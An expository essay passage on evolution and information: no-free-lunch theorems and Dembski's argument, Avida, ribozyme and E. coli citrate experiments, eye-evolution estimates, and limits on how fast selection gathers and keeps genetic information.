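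Now suppose scores change at most once along the row from A to C. This rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, leaving six landscapes. Looking at A and then B finds a 1 in four of them, or 67%. Looking at A and then C finds one in five, or 83%. Choosing two points blindly finds one 72% of the time. A search can now do better or worse than blind sampling, depending on how well it suits the structure.

Igel and Toussaint proved the exact condition for the theorem. All searches perform equally if and only if rearranging a landscape's scores among its points never changes how probable the landscape is (cited in Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016, *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*).

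Everitt and colleagues object that giving all landscapes equal weight favours random ones, since nearly all possible landscapes have no pattern. They instead favour simple landscapes by weighting each one in proportion to 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. With this weighting, some searches do beat others once the search space is large enough.

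Even with this advantage, the average number of trials needed to find the best point grows in proportion to the size of the search space, whatever the search method, because some simple landscapes are very hard to search. In a needle-in-a-haystack landscape, one point scores 1 and all the others score 0. Describing such a landscape with a million points takes only about 20 bits for the needle's position, plus a fixed number for the type of landscape, but finding the needle takes half a million trials on average.

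Everitt and colleagues caution against pessimism, because the constant of proportionality may be tiny and can differ greatly between searches. Their result also concerns finding the best point, while an evolving population only needs to find a better one than it has. Still, a simple landscape is easy to climb only if nearby points also have related scores.

### Does selection only pass on information that was already there?

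The mathematician William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used these theorems against evolution in the book *No Free Lunch* (2002). He argued that evolution can beat blind sampling only on a suitable landscape, and that suitable landscapes are so rare that something must have chosen this one. On this view, selection merely passes on information that the landscape already contained.

Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks later quantified this. Suppose blind sampling hits a target with probability p, and a better search hits it with probability q. They call log₂(q/p) the "active information" of the better search. Averaged evenly over all possible searches, the probability of success is p. So at most a fraction p/q of searches can succeed with probability q or higher, since otherwise the average would exceed p. The improbability of blindly picking such a search, measured in bits,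 is therefore at least log₂(q/p), the active information. For a bicycle lock with 4,096 positions, at most one search in 4,096 is certain to open it on the first attempt, so blindly choosing one is at least as improbable as guessing the combination, which is 12 bits.

The arithmetic is correct, but the baseline is in dispute, as it was with Hoyle's Boeing. The mathematician Olle Häggström argued in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007) that we have no reason to treat all fitness landscapes as equally likely. If they were, changing one letter of a genome would be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome with random letters. But every child is born with dozens of new mutations, and most children are healthy, so real landscapes violate the theorem's assumption. Ordinary chemistry explains this without a designer, because a molecule with one changed letter usually keeps most of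 its shape.

Wesley Elsberry, whose version of the weasel program appeared earlier, and the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit criticized Dembski's broader claim that chance and natural laws can't produce "complex specified information". Dembski uses this term for a result that fits an independent pattern and measures more than about 500 bits. In a 2011 paper, they argued that he sometimes calculates the probability from uniform chance and sometimes from the process that actually produced the result. If he uses uniform chance, ordinary computer programs can generate such information. But if he uses the actual process, we can't calculate the probability of a flagellum without knowing how it arose, which is the question at issue.

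The biologists' main answer, which Wilke gives in similar terms, is that evolution only has to work on biological landscapes rather than on all possible ones, and biological landscapes tend to be smooth enough. The large measured landscapes support this, at least for short stretches of DNA.

Dembski is right that selection alone doesn't explain why it succeeds. The same process of mutation and selection that reaches the best genome on a smooth NK landscape gains only about 24 bits on a random one, so success also depends on the structure of the landscape. That structure needs an explanation, but physics and chemistry can provide one, and a landscape can make improvement possible without containing a description of the organisms that will evolve on it. Wilke thinks the main open problem in evolutionary biology is how genomes map to traits, and in particular how many mutations separate one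 successful form from another.

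## What have experiments shown about building complex structure in steps?

Biologists can't easily learn from living things how many mutations separate one successful form from another, because most of the intermediate forms are extinct. In Avida, the simulated world of short programs, a researcher can save all of them. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to test whether a complex function could evolve in steps, and to see what would happen if the earlier steps brought no reward.

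### Nine functions and their rewards

An Avida genome is a loop of instructions chosen from a set of 26. A program copies itself one instruction at a time and miscopies about one in 400. Its offspring then moves into a nearby space and replaces any program already there. Programs compete for processing time, and those that get more of it reproduce faster.

Each population held 3,600 programs, which began as identical copies of an ancestor with 50 instructions. Fifteen of those instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing.

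A program received more processing time if it read in strings of 32 binary digits and output the correct result of a logical operation on them. Only one of the 26 instructions, "nand", is a logical operation. It gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. To perform any other function, a program has to run nand one or more times and coordinate it with instructions that read, move and output strings. Lenski and colleagues set the reward for each function at 2^n, where n is the smallest number of nands that can produce it.

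| Function | Output is 1 where | Fewest nands | Multiplies processing time by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | neither input is 1 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | exactly one input is 1 | 4 | 16 |
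| EQU | the inputs match | 5 | 32 |

No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest of these functions. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and it couldn't copy itself.

After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations, and none of them evolved it. These populations tested more genomes, 21.5 million each on average compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded, because their programs tended to stay shorter and so reproduced faster. Together they tested about a billion genomes, while there are some 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of the ancestor's length.

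No particular simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. The researchers tried 36 other reward schemes, each leaving out one or two of the simpler functions, with ten populations per scheme. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, and in 124 of the 360 populations.

### One lineage and its setbacks

In one of the 23 successful populations, Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common program at the end. This line had 344 steps, counting only births that introduced at least one mutation. EQU first appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3%, but two lowered it by more than half.

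One of those two was step 110, a mutation that destroyed the NAND function. Only two programs ever carried this version of the genome, and one of them produced the mutation that created EQU. To test whether the harmful mutation had contributed to EQU or merely preceded it, the researchers reversed it in the first program that performed EQU, and the program lost the function.

The lineage crossed a fitness valley because the second mutation arrived before selection had removed the first. The second mutation also destroyed AND. Going by the rewards alone, the program lost factors of 2 and 4 but gained a factor of 32, so it ended up with four times as much processing time as before step 110. In five of the 23 populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

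The first program in this lineage to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function, so EQU was irreducibly complex by Behe's test. But the final mutation supplied only one of the 35. The others were already in place, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions that could serve as parts of EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, and that EQU never evolved without those rewards.

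The reply doesn't show that any particular organ had useful simpler stages, since the researchers chose which functions would be useful. Each new function also at least doubled the processing time a program received, a much larger benefit than a typical beneficial mutation gives an animal or plant. A 32-fold reward outweighs even a large loss of fitness in the steps before it.

### How rare are the results that evolution reaches?

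The Avida experiment doesn't measure EQU's improbability in bits, because nobody knows what fraction of random genomes perform it. Kaneko and Kikuchi (2020), in *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype*, measured how rare each level of fitness is in a simpler model, then observed evolution progress through those levels.

Their model is a network of 32 genes with 80 links, through each of which one gene raises or lowers the activity of another. One gene receives a signal and another produces the output. Fitness is the difference in output between signal off and signal on, so it ranges from 0, when the signal has no effect, to 1, for a perfect switch.

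Good switches are far too rare to find by generating random networks. Kaneko and Kikuchi instead used a method from statistical physics that explores the possible networks by moving one link at a time. They divided the fitness scale into 100 bands and biased the choice of moves until the search visited every band about equally often. Rarer bands needed a stronger bias, so the researchers could calculate each band's probability from the bias.

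About one random network in 10^16 had a fitness of 0.99 or more, which corresponds to 53 bits of functional information. There are about 10^145 possible networks, so about 10^129 of them reach that fitness.

Each generation, the evolutionary simulations replaced the worse half of a population of 1,000 networks with copies of the better half, moving one link in each copy. Lineages reached a fitness of 0.99 within 150 generations, by which point a run had tested at most 76,000 networks. The best of 76,000 random networks would typically represent about 17 bits of optimization, so cumulative selection achieved about 36 bits more with the same number of trials.

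The simulations also suggest that the speed of evolution depends on how sharply networks become rarer as fitness increases. Over most of the fitness scale, each equal increase in fitness made networks rarer by about the same factor, and average fitness rose steadily during evolution. Near the top of the scale, the same increase in fitness made networks much rarer, and evolution slowed at about the same point. Kaneko and Kikuchi suggest that mutations that increase fitness become scarce when there are few fitter networks to reach. They found the same pattern when they made the genes respond more sharply.

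Evolution can be much more likely to produce one network than another, even when both have equally rare fitness and so score the same number of bits. Kaneko and Kikuchi compared evolved networks with randomly sampled ones of the same fitness. The sampled networks most often had 15 links whose loss would seriously reduce fitness, while the evolved ones most often had three. Selection acted only on fitness, but networks with many essential links tend to leave damaged copies, so their lineages die out.

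### Ribozymes from random RNA

In 1993 David Bartel and Jack Szostak ran a similar search with real molecules. They made about 10^15 RNAs, each with 220 random bases, and looked for any that could join another piece of RNA to their own end. Ribozymes that do this are called ligases.

According to Tulane University's lecture notes on the experiment, the RNAs had 16 hours to react. RNAs that succeeded had tagged themselves with the extra piece, so the researchers could catch them on a column and copy them selectively. They then removed the tag and started another round with the copies.

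The early rounds only sorted molecules already in the pool. After three rounds, most of the population were active ligases. *Searching for ribozymes with new and improved properties* (Curtis, 2006) reports that the pool yielded about 65 different ligases. That is roughly one ligase per 2 × 10^13 random sequences, or 44 bits.

In several middle rounds, Bartel and Szostak deliberately copied the survivors with errors. They also shortened the reaction time and reduced the magnesium that helps RNA fold, so only the faster ligases could tag themselves in time. Some common sequences died out, and new ones replaced them. After ten rounds, the best ligases made the reaction about 7 million times faster. MIT News reported in 1995 that the mutated descendants were hundreds of times as efficient as the original 65. Later rounds of optimization produced versions that made the reaction a billion times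 faster.

Blind sampling found the first slow ligases, and mutation and selection made them fast. Nobody has counted how rare the fast ones are among random sequences. If ligases followed the pattern that Carothers and colleagues found for GTP binding, where a tenfold improvement takes about 10 more bits, a hundredfold improvement would take about 20. Blind sampling would then have needed a pool about a million times as large to find the fast ligases.

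One of the ligases, class I, is surprisingly complicated for something from a random pool, because it needs at least 93 bases to work. Ellington Lab's *On ribozymes* (2014) estimates its expected frequency at one in 10^19 sequences, so a pool of 10^15 had about one chance in 10,000 of containing it.

Bartel told MIT News that there are probably thousands or millions of different large ligases for every small one. Each is very rare, but a pool is quite likely to contain some of them. If so, the one in 10^19 chance of getting this particular structure is misleading, just as the chance of getting one exact order of a pack of cards is. The functional information of a ligase this good would be well below the 63 bits which that chance implies.

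Curtis's own experiments tested whether it helps to start from a molecule that already works. He made more than 10^14 variants of a ribozyme and searched them for a different activity, attaching phosphate groups. He found 23 ribozymes that could do this, and they were more common among variants that differed more from the original. The original's shape seems to have been an obstacle, and the two new ribozymes he studied closely had each folded into a different shape from the original's.

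Starting from a working molecule was much more useful for improving an existing activity. Curtis recombined mutations from several related ribozymes and found two groups of mutations, each from a different parent, that sped up the reaction about 30-fold. The groups acted independently, and a ribozyme with both was 600 times as fast as the original.

Researchers have since built much more demanding functions on top of the class I ligase. By 2006, attempts to isolate a ribozyme directly from random sequences that could copy RNA from a template had failed. Bartel's group instead took the ligase, attached a stretch of new random sequence, and selected for copying. Other researchers kept improving the result. For *Witnessing the structural evolution of an RNA enzyme* (2021), researchers made 4 × 10^14 variants of a version that already had 26 mutations, then selected those that could produce a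 working hammerhead ribozyme, a small RNA that cuts other RNAs.

After 14 more rounds, or 52 in all, the core of the copier had rearranged into a new structure, and the copier could make a complete copy of the ligase from which it had evolved. The population had moved off the local peak where some researchers had suspected the copier was stuck.

### Bacteria that grow on citrate

Unlike the ribozyme experiments, Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* doesn't select for a trait that people chose. Lenski founded twelve populations from a single ancestor in 1988, and *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that they have since passed 70,000 generations. They grow in a broth with a little glucose and a lot of citrate, added to bind iron. *E. coli* can't normally grow on citrate when oxygen is present, so the broth contained a large supply of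 food that no population could use.

For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations evolved the ability to use citrate, although billions of mutations occurred in each. Then a variant in one population began to use it. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski described the change in 2008 and considered two explanations. It might have needed one extremely rare mutation, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only after earlier ones.

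The laboratory freezes samples of every population at regular intervals, so the researchers could test this by thawing bacteria from different dates and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, nor among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples sometimes evolved the ability again. At least one earlier mutation, which had appeared by about generation 20,000, had therefore made the ability easier to evolve. Lenski told The Scientist, in *Evolution loves history*, that this was perhaps the most rigorous demonstration of the role of historical accident in evolution.

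Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) then sequenced the bacteria's genomes in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*. *E. coli* already has a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. The key mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a copy of this gene next to a promoter (a switch that turns genes on) that works when oxygen is present. At first the bacteria used citrate poorly, but later mutations made them better at it. An earlier mutation had spread because it helped the bacteria grow on acetate, and it also helped keep the first weak citrate users from dying out.

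Researchers dispute how rare the change is. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew *E. coli* with little or no food other than citrate. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some within 12 generations. The DNA changes were of the same general kind, with extra copies of the transport gene followed by the capture of a promoter. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the long wait in Lenski's experiment was an artefact of its conditions, and that no new gene function had evolved.

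The results are compatible. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that citrate use evolves easily when even a slight ability to take in citrate greatly improves survival. In Lenski's broth, a weak citrate user also had to compete for glucose every day, and the frozen samples show that evolving citrate use there depended on earlier mutations. As with the two sets of Avida populations, the difference was whether the first steps gave an advantage. The transport gene already existed, so citrate use is an example of Jacob's tinkering.

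### An eye in 1,829 steps

No laboratory can repeat the evolution of an eye. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994), Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger instead calculated how long it might take. Their work contains no simulated population or random mutations, although some popular accounts describe it as a computer simulation of evolution.

Nilsson and Pelger start with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a dark layer and a transparent one. The patch first sinks into a pit, so that light from different directions falls on different cells. The opening then narrows, which sharpens the image as in a pinhole camera. Finally, part of the transparent material becomes denser and forms a lens. They use optics to check that vision becomes sharper throughout this sequence.

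"A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve" divides the change from a flat light-sensitive patch to an eye like a fish's into 1,829 steps, each a 1% change in some length, width or protein concentration. Compounded, that is a change by a factor of 1.01^1829, or about 80 million.

To turn steps into generations, they used a standard formula from animal and plant breeding. They assumed that individuals differ from the average by about 1%, that half of this variation is heritable, and that selection is very weak, so that parents are on average only a hundredth of a standard deviation better than the population. The average then changes by

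0.5 × 0.01 × 1% = 0.005% per generation

At this rate, each 1% step takes about 199 generations, and all 1,829 steps take about 364,000. For a small animal that breeds once a year, this is less than half a million years.

The estimate makes pessimistic assumptions that selection is weak and that changes happen one after another, but it also makes the optimistic assumption that useful heritable variation never runs out. It starts with light-sensitive cells already in place and leaves out the nerves and brain that process the image. The optical part of the argument is stronger than the genetic part. It shows that a continuous series of eye shapes exists in which each sees a little better than the last, which answers the question of what use half an eye would be. The number of generations shows only that there would be enough time if mutations kept supplying the next shape.

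### How does copying begin?

All these processes start with something that already copies itself or rely on researchers to copy it. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked whether copying could begin in random computer code without any rewards.

The main experiment began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes in a computer's memory. The programming language has only ten instructions, so most bytes do nothing. At each interaction, the computer joins two randomly chosen strings end to end, runs the result as a program, and separates the halves. A program can read and overwrite its own bytes and those of its partner, so either string may change.

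Little happened at first, because few random strings contained enough instructions to do anything. But in about 40% of runs, a program that copied itself over its partner appeared within 16,000 rounds, after roughly a billion interactions. Its copies overwrote most of the other strings. The programs then competed, and later versions replaced earlier ones.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran the experiment without random mutations, and copiers still appeared because the programs supplied enough variation by rewriting one another. The experiment used no fitness score and didn't need one, since a string that gets itself copied becomes more common anyway.

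The result depends on the programming language. Copiers also arose in several others, but not in one extremely simple language, although the researchers could write a copier in it by hand. They suggested that its shortest copiers are too long to turn up by chance. The first copier can't be too improbable, because it has to arise before there are copied successes to build on, whereas selection can reach much less probable descendants in steps. The experiment also gives every string a working computer to run on, while in chemistry the equivalent machinery has to arise too.

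Length is the main difficulty in chemistry too. According to the Tulane notes, 12 billionths of a gram of RNA can include every possible sequence of 20 bases, but covering every sequence of 40 takes 26 kilograms. A catalyst made of several short pieces could avoid this problem. *Assembly of catalytic complexes from randomized oligonucleotides* (2025) describes searching a library of short RNAs mixed with 256 different pieces of DNA, each 20 bases long. Most of the 1,331 RNAs that the researchers selected needed at least one of the DNA pieces to work.

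The researchers then replaced the 256 pieces with random DNA of the same length. They tested RNAs from six groups that depended on DNA, and those from four groups still worked. These RNAs could function with suitable DNA pieces from a random mixture, so no single molecule had to contain the whole catalyst.

This makes a first catalyst easier to find but harder to inherit. A helper picked up from the surroundings isn't part of the RNA's sequence, so copying the RNA doesn't copy the helper. Selection can build on the combination only if the mixture keeps supplying suitable helpers or something copies them. In the 45-base ribozyme QT45, by contrast, a single sequence contains the whole catalyst, so copying the RNA is enough to pass it on.

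## How fast can natural selection gather information, and how much can it keep?

Once something copies itself, selection can add information to it in every generation, while mutation keeps destroying some of it. Since the 1950s, biologists have tried to calculate how fast selection can add information and when mutation must destroy it just as fast. Early estimates were that selection could add about one bit per generation and that a mammal could maintain something like 100 million useful letters of DNA. Later calculations showed that sexually reproducing populations can in theory far exceed both limits.

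### Paying for change in deaths

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane pointed out in *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957) that a population pays in deaths whenever a better version of a gene replaces a worse one. Suppose the better version has a share p of the population, and in each generation selection kills a fraction s of the individuals that lack it. The deaths come to s(1 − p) of the population, and the better version's share rises by about sp(1 − p). Each unit of increase therefore costs 1/p in deaths. Adding this up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives

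total deaths = ln(1/p₀) × population size

For a version of a gene that starts in one individual in a million, replacing the alternative requires 13.8 times as many deaths as there are individuals alive at any one time. This total doesn't depend on the strength of selection, s, because weaker selection kills fewer individuals in each generation but takes longer. Haldane estimated that deaths typically total 30 times the population for organisms with two copies of each gene. At that figure, if selection can kill an extra tenth of each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations.

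In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura converted these deaths into bits. He defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. Under drift alone, a gene version with a share p₀ has a probability p₀ of taking over, so selection that makes it take over adds log₂(1/p₀) bits. Dividing Haldane's total by this number shows that each bit requires deaths equal to ln 2, or 0.69, of a population. Kimura estimated that selection causes deaths equal to about 0.199 of a population per generation, which is enough for 0.29 bits. From this rate, he estimated that about 10^8 bits had accumulated since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

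Robert Worden proposed a similar limit in 1995, and Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates it. If each pair of parents has B offspring on average, the species gains at most about

log₂(B/2) bits per generation

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of parents who have 16 children. If the population stays the same size, only two of the 16 can take their parents' place. Selection keeps one child in eight, which is log₂(16/2) = 3 bits. Four children per pair would allow 1 bit.

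The argument is simple for asexual organisms. Even if all the offspring of one variety survive, its share of the population can grow by a factor of at most B/2 per generation. If its share grows eightfold each generation, a variety with one chance in 2^30 of turning up at random needs at least ten generations to take over. Waiting for good mutations makes this slower. Worden devotes most of the 1995 paper to arguing that the same limit holds with sexual reproduction, but describes the mathematics as "not rigorous".

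### What recombination changes

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result. In his model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives.

In a population of random genomes with G = 10,000 sites, the average individual has 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 50. If the top half survives, the survivors average 5,040 good sites, because the top half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. When they mate, recombination shuffles their sites. The children also average 5,040, but some inherit more good sites than others, and the standard deviation is again about 50. Selection can therefore add another 40 in the next generation. The gain per generation is about 0.4√G good sites, or 4,000 for a genome of 100 million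 sites.

Without recombination, the spread doesn't come back. *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* (2026) uses much the same model, with 100 creatures of 200 genes each. Every creature has two children, each gene has a 0.2% chance of being miscopied, and the best 100 children survive. The best of the original creatures has about 118 good genes. Its descendants can double in number each generation, so they could fill the population in about seven generations. From then on, the creatures differ only by new mutations, and progress slows to about one gene per generation at most. Recombination could combine good genes from many of the original creatures.

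MacKay counts good sites rather than bits of relative entropy. The two measures differ because a site that is good with probability 0.504 carries almost no information. If recombination shuffles a genome's G sites thoroughly, the chance p that a site is good after t generations is about ½ + ½ sin(0.8t/√G). The genome's entropy relative to a random one is then G(1 − h(p)), where h(p) is the entropy of a single site. The table gives the results for 10,000 sites.

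| Generation | Average number of good sites | Relative entropy (bits) | Worden's limit for four offspring per pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,040 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 10 | 5,399 | 46 | 10 |
| 100 | 8,580 | 4,100 | 100 |

In the first generation, a gain of 40 good sites is less than half a bit, and Worden's limit holds. But relative entropy grows with the square of the shift away from one half, so ten times the shift gives a hundred times as many bits. By the tenth generation the population is far beyond the limit. The choice of definition explains the first row of the table but not the other two.

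### Is additive fitness absurd?

Worden replied to MacKay in 2022, objecting to both his definition and his model. Worden's own measure, genetic information in the phenotype, increases as a species' observable traits become less varied. A species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit.

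By this measure, MacKay's population gains almost no information at first if the only trait is the number of good sites, because the average moves while the spread stays the same. If each site controls a separate visible trait, the population gains 46 bits in ten generations, as in the table. Worden's limit therefore fails in MacKay's model under at least one reasonable choice of traits, and the dispute is about whether the model resembles any real species.

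Worden argues that it doesn't, because fitness is not a sum of separate contributions. Whether a protein folds depends on its whole sequence. A chain of chemical reactions fails if any enzyme is missing, so the enzymes' contributions multiply rather than add. An eye or a brain works only if many details fit together.

MacKay's result still holds if fitness is a product of positive numbers rather than a sum. Selecting the fitter half depends only on how individuals rank, and ranking them by the product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. The serious part of the objection is that some factors can be zero, which is a form of epistasis. Most random changes to a working enzyme's core would ruin the enzyme whatever the rest of the genome was like.

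But MacKay claimed only that fitness is roughly additive locally, for the many small changes available to a population at a given time. Individuals in a living population all have working enzymes and eyes, and they differ in thousands of small ways. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that whole-genome surveys commonly find traits influenced by very many sites with small effects. Additivity is a reasonable approximation for such traits. Worden is right that additivity can't describe how the first working version of an enzyme arose. MacKay also assumes a favorable starting point, a population in which every good version is already common.

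Worden's second argument uses the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It can't appear all at once, so it evolves in ten stages, each needing 4 bits and adding 2%. About one individual in 16 has the right traits for the first stage by chance, and these traits take about 130 generations to spread to half the population. All ten stages take 1,300 generations, so the population gains about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden couldn't think of a way for sex to speed this up, since a 2% advantage spreads at the same speed with or without it.

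Sex can help by letting the stages overlap. If each stage is useful without the others, all ten can spread during the same 130 generations, and recombination brings them together in the same individuals. This gives 0.3 bits per generation, and a thousand such improvements spreading at once would give about 30. Individuals would still typically differ in fitness by no more than about 30%, because nobody would have nearly all of the improvements or nearly none. Worden's slower figure is correct if each stage is useless until the one before it is common.

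### A bound that depends on population size

Hledík and colleagues looked for a limit that holds for any fitness landscape. They measured information by comparing evolution with and without selection, keeping mutation, drift and recombination the same. For any variable U, the information D(U) is the relative entropy of its distribution with selection with respect to its distribution without selection.

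They apply this at three levels. X is the state of the whole population, meaning the share of each genotype. G is the genotype of one individual drawn at random, and Z is a phenotype, such as that individual's height. The three are related by

D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z)

This is the data-processing inequality again, because the state of the population determines the odds of drawing each genotype, and the genotype influences the phenotype. If selection fixes n DNA letters exactly and leaves the rest random, D(G) is 2n bits.

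They also measure the cost of selection in bits. Let x_g be the share of genotype g and w_g its fitness relative to the average. A parent drawn at random has genotype g with probability x_g if there is no selection, and x_g w_g if there is. The cost is the relative entropy between these two distributions:

C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

If only the fitter half breeds, its relative fitness is 2 and C is 1 bit. If only the fittest eighth breeds, C is 3 bits, which is Worden's limit for 16 offspring. When selection is weak, C is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness, another common measure of the cost of selection. A third measure, genetic load, is how far the population's average fitness falls below its highest fitness.

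The proof uses relative entropy to measure the effect of selection on a population's whole history, and calculates it in two ways. Working forwards in time, it adds the information in the starting state to selection's contribution in each generation. Working backwards, it adds the information in the final state to the effect of selection on which route the population took to get there. This last term can't be negative, so the information gained between start and finish is at most the sum of the contributions from each generation.

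A single generation involves kN random draws of a parent, where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 for organisms with two parents. Each draw contributes at most C bits of relative entropy, and bits from independent draws add. So

gain in D(X) per generation ≤ kN × C

Kimura and Worden in effect took C itself as the limit, and this bound is kN times higher. For 100 sexually reproducing individuals with the fitter half breeding, it is 200 bits per generation. The 10,000-site genome in the table gains at most about 76 bits in a generation, so the bound is compatible with MacKay's model even for small populations, though with only 100 individuals, drift would lose many of the good versions.

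### Why weak selection is more efficient

Strong selection falls far short of the upper bound. Suppose a beneficial mutation appears in one member of an asexual population of 100. Without selection, it has a 1% chance of spreading to the whole population.

A breeder could ensure that the mutant takes over by letting only the mutant reproduce. This outcome is worth log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The mutant's relative fitness is 100 and every other individual's is zero, so the cost is also 6.64 bits, and the breeder gains one bit per unit of cost.

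Suppose instead that the mutation gives a constant advantage of 0.01%. Its chance of taking over rises from 1% to about 1.01%, which is a gain of about 7 × 10^−7 bits. The cost, added up over all the generations until the mutation takes over or disappears, is about 7 × 10^−9. That is 100 bits per unit of cost, which equals N. When selection is weak, the information and the total cost are both proportional to the square of the advantage, so their ratio stays close to N.

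The breeder's method is wasteful because it forces the mutation to take over in a single generation, which would almost never happen by drift. Most of the selection goes into making this happen quickly, but only the final outcome counts as information. When selection is weak, drift causes most of the change in the mutation's frequency, and selection slightly changes the odds that the mutation takes over. Each such mutation has little effect, so a population can benefit from this efficiency only if selection acts on a great many sites at once.

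### The error threshold

Gains are useful only if a population can keep them. In the 1970s the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how long the genome of an early replicator could be before copying errors overwhelmed it. If each site has a probability μ of changing, a genome of L sites comes through unchanged with probability of about e^(−Lμ). Suppose selection can discard half of each generation. It can keep a population of perfect copies only if at least half the copies are perfect, which requires

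L < ln 2/μ

With copying errors at 1% of sites, selection can maintain a sequence of at most 69 letters. In longer sequences, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them, which Eigen called an error catastrophe. At this error rate, the 197-letter self-reproducing ribozyme from *Azoarcus* would produce a perfect copy only about one time in seven.

### The 25-megabyte estimate

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay applies similar reasoning to humans. It assumes that each harmful mutation ultimately causes one death. A severe mutation kills its first carrier, while one that adds a 0.01% risk of death spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one. Every useful letter of DNA therefore needs the same amount of selection to protect it, however little it affects survival.

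The essay estimates that selection in mammals gathers about 1 bit per generation and that about one in 10^8 letters is miscopied. It concludes that selection can protect at most about 10^8 letters. At 2 bits per letter, a human's meaningful DNA would fit into 25 megabytes, and nearly all of the genome's other 2.9 billion letters would be junk. Eigen's formula gives a similar limit of 69 million letters, or 17 megabytes.

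Yudkowsky then checked the argument with a short program that simulated a sexually reproducing population in which each pair had four children and the top half survived. The results didn't match the argument. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and found that the information a population could keep grew as 1/μ² instead of 1/μ. In one set of runs, with 1,000 organisms, the 1/μ² scaling held for mutation rates from 3% to 14% per site. When μ is 10^−8, 1/μ² is 100 million times 1/μ.

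One reader changed the program to use asexual reproduction, and the original limit came back. The population kept 6 bits at a mutation rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 bits at 0.05, and 27 bits at 0.025. Eigen's formula gives 6.9, 13.9 and 27.7.

The rule of one death per mutation does not hold in sexually reproducing populations, because one death can remove many mutations. Recombination gives some offspring more harmful mutations than average and others fewer. Selection removes the offspring with the most harmful mutations, and recombination in the next generation again produces some offspring with many.

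Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay and withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation, saying that only "the math I tried to calculate myself" had failed. He stood by the biologist George Williams's argument that selection mostly maintains existing adaptations, and by the Human Genome Project's count of fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes. He also thought that a gain of around one bit per generation fitted the history of life, since nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. These points are reasons to doubt that the human genome is full of information, but they don't establish a maximum for how much it can hold. The failure of the calculation also doesn't show that the genome holds more than 25 megabytes.

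### How much a message bred into flies can hold

In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), the computer scientist Chris Watkins explained where 1/μ² comes from. Watkins imagines a geneticist, Alice, who is in prison and can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She selects flies for many generations and then releases them. Her colleague Bob catches one, sequences its genome and decodes the message. The most information Alice can send this way equals the most that selection can put into a fly.

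One way to store information is to use a short genome and keep every site correct. Each site carries one bit, because Watkins gives sites two possible versions instead of four, and the genome can hold at most Eigen's limit of ln 2/μ bits.

The other method is to use a very long genome and only slightly bias each site. If a fraction p of the sites match Alice's target, the genome holds about 2.9L(p − ½)² bits. Mutation reduces p by 2μ(p − ½) in each generation. Selecting the better half raises it by about 0.4/√L, as in MacKay's model. The two balance when

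p − ½ = 0.2/(μ√L)

Substituting this into the formula for the number of bits cancels L, so the genome holds about 0.115/μ² bits. At a mutation rate of one in 1,000, that is about 115,000 bits, compared with 690 for the short genome. The population must have more than about 1/(4μ) members, which is 250 at this mutation rate.

Asexual flies can't use the second method. Watkins shows that they can hold only on the order of ln(N)/μ bits, however strictly Alice selects them. To match the sexual flies, their population would have to grow exponentially with 1/μ.

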